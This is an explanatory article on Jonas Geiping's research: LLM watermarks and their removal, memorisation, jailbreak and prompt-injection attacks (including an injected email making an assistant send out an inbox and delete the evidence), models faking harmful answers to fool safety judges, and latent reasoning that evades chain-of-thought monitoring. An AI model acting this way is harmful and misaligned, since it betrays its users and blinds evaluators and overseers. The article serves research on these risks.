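# Jonas Geiping's views on AI safety, security research and open models

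## Who Jonas Geiping is and why he studies safety together with efficiency

Jonas Geiping is a machine-learning researcher in Tübingen, Germany. He studies how people can manipulate AI systems, what developers can do about it, and how to build such systems with less computation. He studied mathematics before taking a doctorate in computer science, according to Cyber Valley's podcast notice *The Challenges of Making AI Safe and Efficient* (2024). According to Schmidt Sciences' profile *Jonas Geiping*, he earned the doctorate at the University of Siegen, where he worked on optimisation in computer vision and on the security of machine learning, and then held postdoctoral posts at Siegen and the University of Maryland. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic funder that counts him among the researchers in its AI Safety Science programme. Since October 2023 he has led the Safety- and Efficiency-aligned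 Learning group, a joint group of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. In 2025 he won the German Pattern Recognition Award for work that the Max Planck Institute describes as covering safety, security and efficiency.

Geiping teaches both safety and efficiency. His *Teaching* page lists two courses at the University of Tübingen for summer 2026. One was a seminar on the engineering that makes language models run more efficiently. The other, *AI Safety*, which he taught with Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko, covered adversarial robustness, jailbreaks, alignment, interpretability, watermarking and AI control. According to its course page, *AI Safety* was for master's students in machine learning, computer science and related fields, and concentrated on large language models and AI agents.

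That syllabus uses most of the field's vocabulary. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, which can then answer questions, write code and use tools. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers and users intend. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model behave in a way its developers did not intend, and adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such inputs. A jailbreak is an adversarial attack that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, which the model may then follow. Data poisoning means altering the training data so that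 the trained model behaves badly. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a network. AI control is the study of how to use a model safely even if its alignment has failed.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developers have published its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer. Latent reasoning is extra computation a model does in its internal numerical states instead of in written text. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that lets someone recognise the output as machine-made.

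### Where his views are on record

Geiping's home page is the plainest evidence of what he cares about because it is in the first person, but it is short, consists largely of questions, and dates from when he was starting his group. The sites of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems repeat its wording in the third person, and *Jonas Geiping*, his biography on the site of the machine-learning podcast TWIML, follows it more loosely, so the four pages are close to a single statement.

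The papers are more exact and less personal. Geiping shares first authorship of the 2023 watermark paper with John Kirchenbauer, so it is fair to treat its claims as his. His views are harder to infer from some other papers. In *Research*, his list of publications, he includes a 2024 position paper on safety and security with twenty-five authors, and outsiders cannot tell which of them would defend which sentence.

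Geiping speaks for himself on podcasts, but the hosts write the episode notes. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen advertised the Cyber Valley episode of December 2024 as a discussion of what makes it hard for a system to be both safe and efficient, but the advertisement doesn't show how he answered. His most recent statements come from two German press briefings, in May and August 2026. He spoke in German, so any English version is a translation. Science Media Center Germany, which puts journalists in touch with scientists, keeps an expert profile of him titled *Dr. Jonas Geiping*.

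### The claim about safety and efficiency

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes in its overview of the group that safety and efficiency "may seem at first glance as unrelated", but that large language models need both. The group looks for learning algorithms that serve both. Its founding claim, that models need both, is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that safety and efficiency are related.

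Several of the group's examples link safety to efficiency, because a company has good reason to leave out a safety measure that makes its model slower, more expensive or worse. So the group wants training methods that make a model memorise less of its training text, and watermarks that don't interfere with the model's purpose. Efficiency also affects who can do the research. Under a grant called DemocAI, from a US Department of Energy programme, the group builds and maintains training pipelines for very large computers, and uses them to study memorisation and privacy risks at a scale academics had not reached before. The group often starts with an audit, such as testing jailbreaks, measuring how far image generators copy an artist's style, or tracing how the training data shape a finished model.

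Geiping also asks the reverse question, which is more interesting: "How do efficiency modifications impact the safety of these models?" An efficiency modification lets a model do more with the same computation, or as much with less. TWIML's examples are averaging the weights of models and recursive computation, in which a model reuses the same layers several times before it answers. Such changes could affect safety. Developers may test one form of a model and release a more efficient one, or a change may move part of the model's work to a place where people cannot read it. The second possibility is the worry about Huginn, the open latent-reasoning model that Geiping and colleagues released in 2025. The group's pages do not answer the question, and neither do the three pieces of work that follow, since each is a safety measure designed to be efficient, which is the easier half of the programme.

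### The 2023 watermark

In January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT appeared, *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to mark text while a model writes it. To produce a token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 or more. It then turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The watermark acts between the scoring and the draw.

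The software first runs the preceding token through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a number. That number starts a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, holding a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list holding the rest. The software then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, and the model draws its token as usual. The next token gets a new split because the preceding token has changed.

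A cruder version bans red tokens outright. This watermark is easy to detect but harms the prose, because after "Barack" the word "Obama" may be on the red list and the model would have to write something else. Adding a constant avoids most of this harm because it mainly affects choices where the model has several good options. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, the model picks a green word about 88% of the time instead of 50% when many words are equally good. If it gave a red word a probability of 99%, it still picks that word about 96% of the time.

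The detector does not need the model. Anyone who knows the hash function and the generator can recompute the lists and count the green tokens G among the T tokens of a text. A writer who knows nothing of the rule will hit green at the rate γ, so the count should lie near γT. The test measures how far it lies above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

If an unwatermarked text has 100 words, each counted as one token, and γ = 0.5, the expected number of green words is 50, with a standard deviation of 5. If 70 are green, z = 20/5 = 4. A count that high occurs in about one in 30,000 texts without a watermark.

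Geiping and his co-authors tested this on OPT-1.3B, a small open model, by having it write about 500 continuations of news-like texts, each 200 tokens long. They set the detection threshold at z = 4, or roughly 128 green tokens out of 200. The detector caught 98.4% of the texts, which had about 160 green tokens on average. Nearly all the misses were texts in which the model had little choice of words, typically because it was reciting a memorised passage. They acknowledge in the paper that a person and a machine will complete "The quick brown fox" or a standard line of code in the same way, which leaves no room for a watermark to distinguish them.

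Repetition causes a different error. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article about the former president gains a green token every time it names him, and could exceed the threshold. The proposed remedy is to count each repeated pair only once.

### Rewriting, and models that anyone can run

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate how much editing the watermark survives in the version that bans red tokens. An attacker who knows the rule and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens can turn at most 400 red, because each change also resets the lists for the next token. That leaves 600 green tokens and z ≈ 6.3, still far above the detection threshold. The attacker has to change about a quarter of the text to remove the watermark.

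*Watermarks in the Sand (2023)* proves that strong watermarking of generative models is impossible under mild assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker cannot remove it without making the output noticeably worse. Roughly, an attacker who can make small changes to a text and check that it is still good can keep making them until the watermark is gone.

Some months before that proof, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) had addressed rewriting in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They accept that rewriting weakens a watermark and ask how much text a detector then needs. Paraphrasers tend to keep some phrases of the original, and any remaining surplus of green tokens adds up over a longer text. If a rewrite leaves green tokens 20% more common than chance (60 in 100 instead of 50), z reaches 4 after 400 tokens by the paper's formula. If the surplus is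 only 10%, it takes 1,600 tokens.

Their experiments partly support this. They had GPT-3.5 and a purpose-built paraphrasing model rewrite marked texts, then measured the detector's chance of ranking a marked text above an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The score stayed above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600. Human volunteers who tried to remove the mark did better than the models, but the detector still usually found it after about 800 tokens, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000.

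This answer works well for essays but is weak for short messages. Eight hundred tokens is around 600 words, and many of the harms the paper opens with, such as social media bots and fake product reviews, involve much shorter texts. The attackers in the experiments also did not know the hashing rule. The experiments do not contradict the proof, because it concerns an attacker who keeps going, while the volunteers and paraphrasing models acted more like a student or a spammer would.

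The other standing objection is that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave the watermark out, because they control the code that draws the tokens, which is where the watermark is applied. The researchers concede this. They offered the 2023 method for "proprietary" models, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues write that the drawback of all such systems is that the model's owner has to adopt them.

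### Goldfish and Binoculars

The watermark failed on memorised text, which is also a problem in itself because a model that can recite its training data can leak private details and infringe copyright. In 2024 Abhimanyu Hans, Geiping and others proposed the "goldfish loss" to counter memorisation. In ordinary training, a model predicts each next token of a text, and the loss measures its errors and is used to correct it. The goldfish loss leaves a random subset of tokens out of that calculation. The model still reads those tokens, but it isn't trained to predict them at those positions.

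When the model recites the passage, it has to guess each skipped word, and after one wrong guess the rest usually departs from the original. Suppose training skips every fourth word and the model guesses a skipped word correctly half the time. To recite 100 words, it needs 25 correct guesses in a row, a chance of about 1 in 33 million. Training has to skip the same words each time the passage recurs in the data, or the model would learn them on a later pass. The group tested the method on Llama-2 models with billions of parameters, some already trained and some trained from scratch. It significantly reduced the text they could extract, with little to no effect on standard benchmarks. This is about as close as the group's work comes to improving safety without hurting performance, but the method guards only against verbatim recitation. A model can still learn a private fact and reproduce it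 in other words.

For text without a watermark, Hans, Geiping and colleagues presented a detector called Binoculars in the same year. A simple detector would measure how surprising a text is to a language model, because machine text tends to be predictable. This fails when the prompt is strange, since a tax guide in the form of a sea shanty looks surprising whoever wrote it. Binoculars therefore uses two closely related models and divides the surprise of the text by how surprising one model's predictions are to the other. Human writing tends to score higher on this ratio than machine writing. The detector needs no training data and no help from the company that made the model. It detected over 90% of samples from ChatGPT and other models of the time, while wrongly flagging 1 in 10,000 human texts.

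In principle, this fills the gap that open-weight models leave. But the figure describes the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 and may not hold for the models of late 2026. Another reason for caution is that Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in the group's earlier work, found an older detector of the same family less reliable than a watermark once someone had tampered with the text.

### Watermarking in 2026

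Large companies have now begun to mark their text because of European law. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine, and its transparency duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. In June, the European Commission announced a voluntary code of practice explaining how to comply, in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft had agreed to the code by August, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, which also notes an exemption for very short text. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026, according to Le360's *Anthropic begins marking Claude-generated content with invisible watermarks*.

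The method in use is related to the 2023 one. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, and traces the idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. As in the green-list scheme, a secret key and the few preceding words steer the choice of the next word, and a detector with the key can check for the pattern afterwards. But here the key replaces the source of randomness and leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, whereas the green-list scheme gives a bonus to one group of words. Anthropic reports no loss of quality in its own tests. The weak spots it lists resemble those in the 2023 paper: short texts, factual statements with one right answer, exact code, and anything that somebody rewrites completely.

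OpenAI followed in October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company's numbers support the description. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target of 1% false alarms, but only 17% once a quarter of the words have changed. The 2023 experiment caught 98.4% of passages of the same length, with a false-alarm rate some 300 times lower. The results are not directly comparable, because the models and texts differ and Kirchenbauer and colleagues pushed the word choice hard, which a company that sells good prose may not want to do. Still, the 2023 figure was too optimistic as a forecast for commercial use. A May study for the European Commission (2026) took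 a middle view and called the existing techniques promising. Its criteria included resistance to editing, how hard a mark is to forge, and whether one detector could serve the text of every provider.

On that last criterion, the 2023 design had the attraction that its detector could be public, but companies now keep their keys secret, so outsiders depend on them. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to establish without the key whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which the company says it marks, carries a watermark. The test has the model copy out a number and then pick one of four fruits; under a watermark, the pick should shift with the digits just before it. A published version of the test found no such shift in ten configurations. A redesigned version, with forty-digit numbers, found a clear shift that was absent in two sibling models Anthropic listed as unmarked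 at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the numbers, which broke the rules Desyatirikov had fixed in advance, so the formal verdict was inconclusive. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift of about that size. By 8 November Anthropic was listing the two siblings as marked, and when Desyatirikov tested them again, one had acquired the same shift, this time without refusals. That is decent evidence for a watermark, though it still depends on the company's account of which models carried one and when.

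## What research on attacks is for, and whether models can be made safe

Geiping's broadest questions concern people who set out to make a model misbehave, which watermarks and the goldfish loss do nothing to prevent. On its ELLIS Institute Tübingen page, *Safety- and Efficiency- aligned Learning*, his group asks, "Can we ever make these models 'safe', and how do we define this?" and whether there are feasible technical solutions that reduce harm. In an older first-person version on the institute's site, Geiping wondered more bluntly whether every language model API, the interface through which customers send requests to a model, is "an invitation for the user to jailbreak it".

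A measure can reduce harm without making a model safe, and most of what Geiping has said since fits that distinction. He doubts that anyone can guarantee a model's safety, but he thinks some measures help.

The group usually starts with an audit, and the history of the field gives a good reason to do so. In 2014 researchers reported that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. Others proposed many defences over the next decade. Later tests found flaws in most of them, often using standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out. A developer has little idea whether a defence works until someone has seriously tried to break it.

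### The 2024 argument

Geiping made his fullest case for studying attacks in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu et al., 2024), written with five colleagues at the University of Maryland. He and his coauthors thought the discussion of jailbreaks was too narrow. They wanted to know whether anyone can confine a language model at all, or whether users who can type whatever they like can get any result the model is technically capable of producing.

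They admit that the question may seem academic for a chatbot, which only returns text. At worst, someone receives text they were not supposed to get, or has a travel company's assistant do their homework. The possible harm is greater once a model can act. In their example, a malicious message could cause an assistant that reads and answers email to send the whole inbox to a stranger and then delete the evidence. If a model directs a robot, they see no limit to the possible harm.

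So the argument doesn't depend on jailbreaks having already hurt anyone. The weakness already exists, and its consequences grow as companies give models more tools and permissions, even if attackers learn nothing new. Geiping and colleagues add that jailbreaks are only one kind of attack. Others mislead the user, overload the service or extract confidential instructions, and could already harm applications at the time.

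They conclude that developers must, for now, treat any output a model generates from user input as insecure. They write of free text input in general that "fundamentally, there might be no fix for this." They are a little more hopeful about one cause, which is that models mix up ordinary language and computer code. Developers want models to learn both, since a coding assistant needs both, and the resulting confusion "appears hard to resolve".

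The "might" is warranted, because experiments showing that attacks work can't prove that no defence ever will. The researchers also did not attack commercial systems, though they considered doing so a small step. The practical advice holds either way, because a developer who can't trust a model's output has to limit what the surrounding software lets the model do. The researchers say they published the attacks to convince people who build such applications that the problem exists.

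Geiping discussed the paper on two podcasts that spring. The show notes for TWIML AI's *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything with Jonas Geiping* (2024) mention the risk of agents that interact with the real world, and the use of open models in security research. Bradley Arsenault, the host of The Prompt Desk, wrote in the notes to *Prompt Injections to Coerce any LLM to do Anything You Want* (2024) that prompt injections might be the biggest risk in deploying language models. This is Arsenault's judgement; the paper covers what attackers can make a model do and contains no estimate of how often they do it.

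### Prompt injection in practice

Later in 2024 Geiping gave an invited talk titled *When do adversarial attacks against language models matter?* at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In an October 2024 report, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), including Geiping, compared popular attacks under the same realistic assumptions about the attacker. The attacks succeeded less often against modern safety-trained models than earlier work had reported.

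At a German press briefing in May 2026, published as Science Media Center's *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?* (2026), a moderator asked whether agents that answer email give hackers a new way in. Geiping returned to the inbox example and said that researchers had not yet seen much of this in practice, because it is hard to build an attack on a model that works reliably enough for someone to profit from it. But he expects attackers to have more incentive where companies let models make decisions on their own, for instance in customer service. He left open whether models will stay vulnerable.

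This changes the emphasis but is consistent with the 2024 paper. An attack that works once in a hundred attempts proves that a weakness exists, but a criminal may have no use for it if each failure risks discovery. The same attack becomes attractive when the agent can issue refunds or move money.

His observation about practice is harder to rely on because it is a researcher's impression, given without numbers. In his own example the agent deletes the evidence, so successful attacks of that sort would be among the hardest to count.

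### How companies protect their models

At the same briefing, Geiping said that companies have no simple way to stop people using models for cyberattacks, so they use defence in depth, a series of imperfect barriers. The first is a classifier, a separate program that examines each request and blocks those that look like part of an attack. The second is the model's own training, which should lead it to recognise a harmful request and decline.

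Layered defenses reduce the risk but don't eliminate it. Suppose the classifier misses one harmful request in ten, and the model then answers one in ten of those. If the two fail independently, one harmful request in a hundred gets an answer. In practice they may fail together, because a disguise that gets past the classifier can also mislead the model. Even at one in a hundred, someone who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

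Geiping gave two reasons why the layers fall short. One is that companies are always a step behind, because they see how people attack one model and then train the next to resist those attacks. This works on known attacks, and he noted that pretexts that often worked on older models no longer work on the better ones. But it cannot make a company completely certain about attacks it hasn't seen.

The other reason is that models lack context. A model has only the request it is given, and a small part of an attack can look like ordinary software maintenance. Only the user knows what the parts are for. Geiping said that attackers can often still exploit this in current models.

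Missing context looks like the harder of the two problems to fix by adding caution. Konrad Rieck, who researches machine learning and security at the Technical University of Berlin, pointed out on the same panel that defenders also need to know whether someone could exploit a flaw in their software. If an attacker and a defender send the same request, a stricter classifier will block both.

When a journalist asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI could go on withholding versions of their newest models, Geiping called limited release a good step. It gives a company time to learn, with selected partners, what the model can do and to repair its safeguards before everyone has access. He added that nobody can rule out a leak, and that other providers may be tempted to release their models widely before they have finished testing.

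At the end, the moderator asked whether anyone can still make such capable models safe. Geiping said this was hard to predict, but he was hopeful that models may gain more context, better memory and a better understanding of what a user wants, and so refuse more of the requests they should refuse. He said only that attacks might become harder for average users, which leaves out determined experts. An attacker who splits the work between models from different companies would still be the only one who sees the whole task.

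### Why attack success is hard to measure

Whether safeguards seem to be improving depends on how researchers measure them. They usually use the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. In older work on images, researchers only had to check whether the model gave the wrong label. With language models, according to *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025), someone has to assess carefully what harm the text could do. There are far too many answers for people to read, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, assess them.

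*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2026) starts from the three qualities that developers want in a model: honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. Geiping is the last of the paper's nine authors, and the first, Alexander Panfilov, is a doctoral student in his group. A harmful request brings the three qualities into conflict. Models usually refuse, which gives up helpfulness, but some give up honesty instead, appearing to comply while producing an answer that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or useless.

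An unofficial summary on the site Paper Notes describes the experiment and its results. The researchers first told more than 80 models that a request made it impossible to keep all three qualities, and showed them examples of giving up each one. Each model then had to reason in writing, choose which quality to give up, and answer. Many leading models chose dishonesty, but the pattern was erratic even within a family. Grok-3 rarely chose it, while Grok-3-mini and Grok-4 often did. None of the three explanations the researchers tested, which included the type of training and a general tendency to lie, fitted the results. More capable models gave more convincing fake answers, but they were not clearly more willing to fake them.

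In the second experiment, they instructed models to write fake harmful answers, removed any refusals, and passed the rest to a set of widely used judges. None could reliably tell the fakes from real harmful answers, including two judges designed to score an answer's accuracy separately from the model's willingness to give it. If a judge counts 60 out of 100 answers as harmful and 45 of those are fakes, the benchmark reports a success rate of 60% when the true rate is 15%. The experiment does not show how many published scores are wrong, or by how much, because the models were told to fake their answers.

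The researchers also needed questions with checkable answers, because few people can tell whether a chemical formula works. They used a set from *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), which rewords ordinary maths problems to mention dangerous subjects. A companion set mentions magical creatures and potions instead, to show whether unfamiliar wording alone causes mistakes. If a model solves a problem about potions but fails the same problem about weapons, lack of ability is unlikely to be the reason.

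To detect the fakes, Panfilov and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. According to Paper Notes, the probes flagged at least 99.6% of the fake answers from three open models of about 32 billion parameters, and between 0.5% and 4.8% of answers to ordinary requests. They did less well on the maths problems and failed on small models. When the researchers shifted the internal states along the direction the probe had found, the share of dishonest wrong answers in maths rose from about 52% to 96%. Shifting them the other way cut it to 5%. This is good evidence that the probe had detected something that produces the behaviour.

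Other work gives less reason to rely on probes. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate, but judged the method insufficient as a robust defence. In 2026 Sachin Kumar tested deception probes on Google's Gemma 3 models and reported that they score very well on clean benchmarks but far worse when the test data differ from the training data. Outside auditors also can't use probes on a closed model unless the company gives them access to the model's internal states.

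The study complicates Geiping's case for attack research, because an audit that counts fake answers as successes makes a model look easier to break than it is. Fake answers may even protect the model. When the researchers told a model to fake its answers, an automated attack settled on results that a judge counted as successes, although the probe classed 96% of them as fakes. The researchers warn against relying on this protection, because it could give developers false confidence and the dishonesty could spread to other tasks.

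### Disagreement about harm and defences

Some critics think much attack research addresses the wrong problems. The speaker in *How (not) to hack AI?*, a 2025 ICML workshop talk, argued that people can write attacks on language models by hand far more easily than attacks on image classifiers. Yet attacks found by advanced optimisation take up a disproportionate share of the literature, and few researchers ask whether they matter for real safety problems. The criticism applies to the 2024 paper, which relied on optimised attacks.

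Nicholas Carlini, a well-known researcher on such attacks, gives the best answer to the critics in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. His example is an altered photo of a cat that a model labels as guacamole with 99% confidence. Carlini says that nobody will ever use that attack, but that it points to something fundamental about how these models work. Geiping made a similar argument in 2024. In his 2026 remark about reliability and profit, he concedes something to the critics, because researchers can learn a great deal about neural networks from an attack without learning much about this year's risks.

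There is evidence that defences have improved. Boreiko and colleagues found lower success rates, and Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, report that attacks succeed less often against larger models and that loose scoring had exaggerated their success. But defences may still not be good enough, since an attacker can keep trying even when the success rate is low. Lukas Struppek of the safety research organisation FAR.AI is more pessimistic. The Gesellschaft für Informatik's announcement of his September 2026 talk, *Safeguards in the Wild*, describes safety mechanisms as often inadequate in practice. The German science magazine Spektrum reports that getting around them often takes no sophisticated hack. Both claims concern how easily safeguards fail, not how much damage follows.

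The firmest figure for damage at the May briefing came from Rieck. Rieck's team tested phishing emails personalised to trick a particular person into clicking a link, and found that personalisation almost tripled the share of people who clicked. As Rieck noted, a click is only the first step, and not all of those people would have gone on to hand over their data. The team used open-weight models on its own computers, where no company's classifier sees the requests, so it did not have to break into anyone's model. Geiping agreed that phishing of this kind does not need the newest models.

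## Open models, Huginn and reasoning that is not written out

Rieck's phishing test used open-weight models, and much of the research in Geiping's field also depends on them. Optimised attacks like those he and his coauthors used in 2024 need the model's parameters, because the software uses them to calculate which change of wording will push the model towards the desired answer. The probes that caught fake harmful answers also need access to the model's internals, which a company can refuse. According to the host's notes to Geiping's 2024 TWIML AI interview, the two discussed how open models make such research possible.

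His views on European open models are harder to establish. The show notes for The Information Bottleneck's *Recurrent-Depth Models and Latent Reasoning with Jonas Geiping* (2025) list a chapter on them that lasts under 90 seconds, but include no description of what he said.

His releases are better evidence. Many developers of open-weight models publish little besides the parameters, but Geiping and his coauthors also published Huginn's training data, training code and several intermediate versions, so outsiders can study how the model's behaviour developed as well as what it does now. At least three outside groups have since examined its internal states without needing his permission.

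### How Huginn works

An ordinary language model passes each token through a fixed stack of layers once. To spend more computation on a hard question, the model usually has to write out more intermediate steps. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) instead built a model that runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing each token. They named it Huginn, after a raven in Norse mythology whose name means "thought".

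Huginn has three parts. Two input layers, P, turn the text x into a numerical form e. A block of four layers, R, then updates an internal state s as many times as the user wants. Two output layers, C, turn the last state into probabilities p for the next token. With r repeats:

e = P(x)

s₀ = random numbers

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The block receives the text e again at every repeat, along with the state from the previous repeat. To see why, suppose R averages e and the current state, and e is 10. From a starting state of 2, the states run 6, 8, 9, 9.5 and so on towards 10. From a starting state of 30, they run 20, 15, 12.5 and also approach 10. The result depends on the text rather than the random start. If R only halved the state and never received e again, the state would approach zero whatever the text. The rule Huginn learned in training is far more complicated,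 but the researchers found that it also follows similar paths from different random starts.

With 32 repeats, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers, although the model stores only eight.

The researchers varied the number of repeats at random during training so that the model would learn to work at many depths. The average was 32, with most draws below that and a few far above. To save memory, they traced errors back through only the last eight repeats. They had enough computing time for one full-scale run, on 4,096 graphics processors of the American supercomputer Frontier, and their first two attempts failed. In the first, the internal states of all the tokens in a text became identical. In the second, the model learned early to ignore the state from the previous repeat, so 32 repeats predicted text no better than one. The third attempt produced Huginn, which has 3.5 billion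 parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens.

### What the repeats achieve

More repeats helped a great deal on some tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, Huginn solved none with one repeat and about 35% with 32, or 42% under more lenient marking. On SciQ, which largely tests recall of scientific facts, it reached 92% after eight repeats and gained little from more. The researchers also trained an otherwise identical model on the same data without the repeats. After 180 billion tokens each, that model solved about 2% of the GSM8K problems and Huginn solved 9%.

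The twin used much less computation, however, so it was easy to outperform. Training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary model of 32 billion parameters. In the conference version of the paper, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues list results for such a model, an early version of OLMo 2 also trained on 800 billion tokens. Huginn scored higher on GSM8K, 35% to 27%, but much lower on MMLU, 31% to 59%. MMLU is a broad test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. These results fit the researchers' expectation that a small model with many repeats would be better at reasoning than at storing facts, but Huginn's training data leaned heavily towards maths and code, which may also explain the pattern. They say that a precise comparison with ordinary models, or with models that write out their reasoning, would take more computing time.

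*LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a paper by other researchers, credits Huginn with showing at scale that repeats improve reasoning. It also restates the Huginn paper's comparison with a model of 50 billion parameters, which concerns how much computation Huginn can use, not how good its answers are. *LoopCoder-v2* notes that each repeat takes time and that, in standard software, the memory for earlier tokens grows with the number of repeats. Geiping and colleagues had partly addressed these problems in 2025. Huginn can overwrite the stored results of earlier repeats, and can stop when two successive repeats give almost the same prediction, with little effect on its scores. However, the repeats it does run still have to run one after another.

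*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) raised a more serious challenge. Huginn's high GSM8K scores came from prompts that encourage a model to write out its steps, so it was reasoning in writing as well as internally. When Lu and colleagues told it to give only the final answer, its score rose from 3.1% with four repeats to 4.9% with 32, and stayed there even with 256. With written steps, it solves 25% under the same strict marking. The original paper says in a caption that the model "improves entirely by reasoning in latent space", which is hard to reconcile with these results. The repeats clearly help Huginn, but on maths problems they seem to help mainly with choosing the next written step.

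### Can anyone oversee reasoning that is not written out?

Someone who reads a model's chain of thought may notice the model planning something its developers would not want. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Its many authors include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) restates the argument that today's models cannot do hard enough tasks without writing out the steps, so they have to reveal their reasoning. Developers could lose that advantage by changing how they reward models in training, or by adopting latent reasoning, which lets a model reason without writing out the steps.

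Geiping and his coauthors present unwritten reasoning as an advantage. They write that their approach "can capture types of reasoning that are not easily represented in words", such as spatial thinking and physical intuition, and that it seems wasteful to force every internal step through a single written token. TWIML AI's *Scaling Up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning with Jonas Geiping* (2025) compares written and unwritten reasoning to thoughts that people do and do not put into words.

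Geiping states the drawback of latent reasoning most plainly on a slide in *What's so interesting about models with recurrent depth?*, where one of his takeaways is "Harder to analyze model behavior -> requires representation analysis". Representation analysis means studying a model's internal numerical states instead of its text. He therefore accepts that latent reasoning makes a model harder to understand, but it's unclear from this line whether he thinks representation analysis can replace a readable chain of thought. The Information Bottleneck later spent about four minutes on safety and interpretability, but its notes include only the chapter title. He continued to promote the design in a 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Promise of Recurrent Depth for Efficient Reasoning*.

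The Huginn paper contains a first attempt at such analysis. The researchers plotted how each token's state moved from one repeat to the next. Many states settled at a point, some circled, and some drifted steadily in one direction. When they gave Huginn an unsafe question, the states for the key words, "really wrong", took longest to settle, and the model then refused to answer. An observer can therefore see where the model does the most work, but is still far from seeing what that work consists of.

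Lu and colleagues tried to read the content of Huginn's state by converting it into words partway through the repeats, either directly or by way of the output layers. Their test questions were sums such as 2 × 3 + 1. If Huginn worked in steps, the 6 should appear before the 7. In the 67 questions they analysed, the intermediate and final answers both became more likely early on, and the final answer was usually ahead. The two methods of conversion also gave different results from the same state, with one producing digits and the other "unity" and "friendships". The researchers found little evidence of a readable chain of thought but did not rule one out. Huginn answered only 19% of such sums correctly, which made a chain of thought harder to find in this test.

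*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour BlueDot Impact student project, reported more hopeful results. When asked for 732 + 359, Huginn favoured a wrong digit up to the 22nd repeat and the right one from the 23rd, and ended at 1091. This shows that the guess improved, but not how the model improved it. The project also makes the best case against relying on written reasoning, which is that a chain of thought can be unreadable or can give reasons other than the ones behind the answer.

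*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far. Wang and Reid estimated how a small change at each point in the computation would alter a later state, averaged over 1,000 passages of text. This let them translate a state into words and also push it towards a chosen word. In Huginn, this worked only about two repeats ahead. Within that range, they could redirect the model's own computed content into words 98% of the time. When they inserted a concept from outside, Huginn named it in none of 97 attempts.

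Wang and Reid ran the same tests on Ouro, another model that repeats its layers. Ouro's developers trained it so that the state at the end of every round could already produce the next word. At those points, the readout matched the model's final choice up to 92% of the time, compared with 71% one layer before the last of them. Training therefore partly determines how readable latent reasoning is, and a developer who cared about oversight could train a model to have more such points.

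The warning is reasonable on this evidence, and Geiping concedes its first half on his slide. Huginn is a poor test of the rest, because it does little multi-step reasoning without writing, and researchers have tried to read sums and simple facts in it rather than a plan that a model has some reason to hide. A much stronger model of the same design could be worse in both respects. Outsiders could study that model this way only if its developers were open enough to let them.

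### AI that finds software flaws

A 3.5-billion-parameter model that fails most school maths problems poses little danger. Whether to release models openly is a harder question when they can break into computers, and much of the May 2026 briefing published by Science Media Center was about that question.

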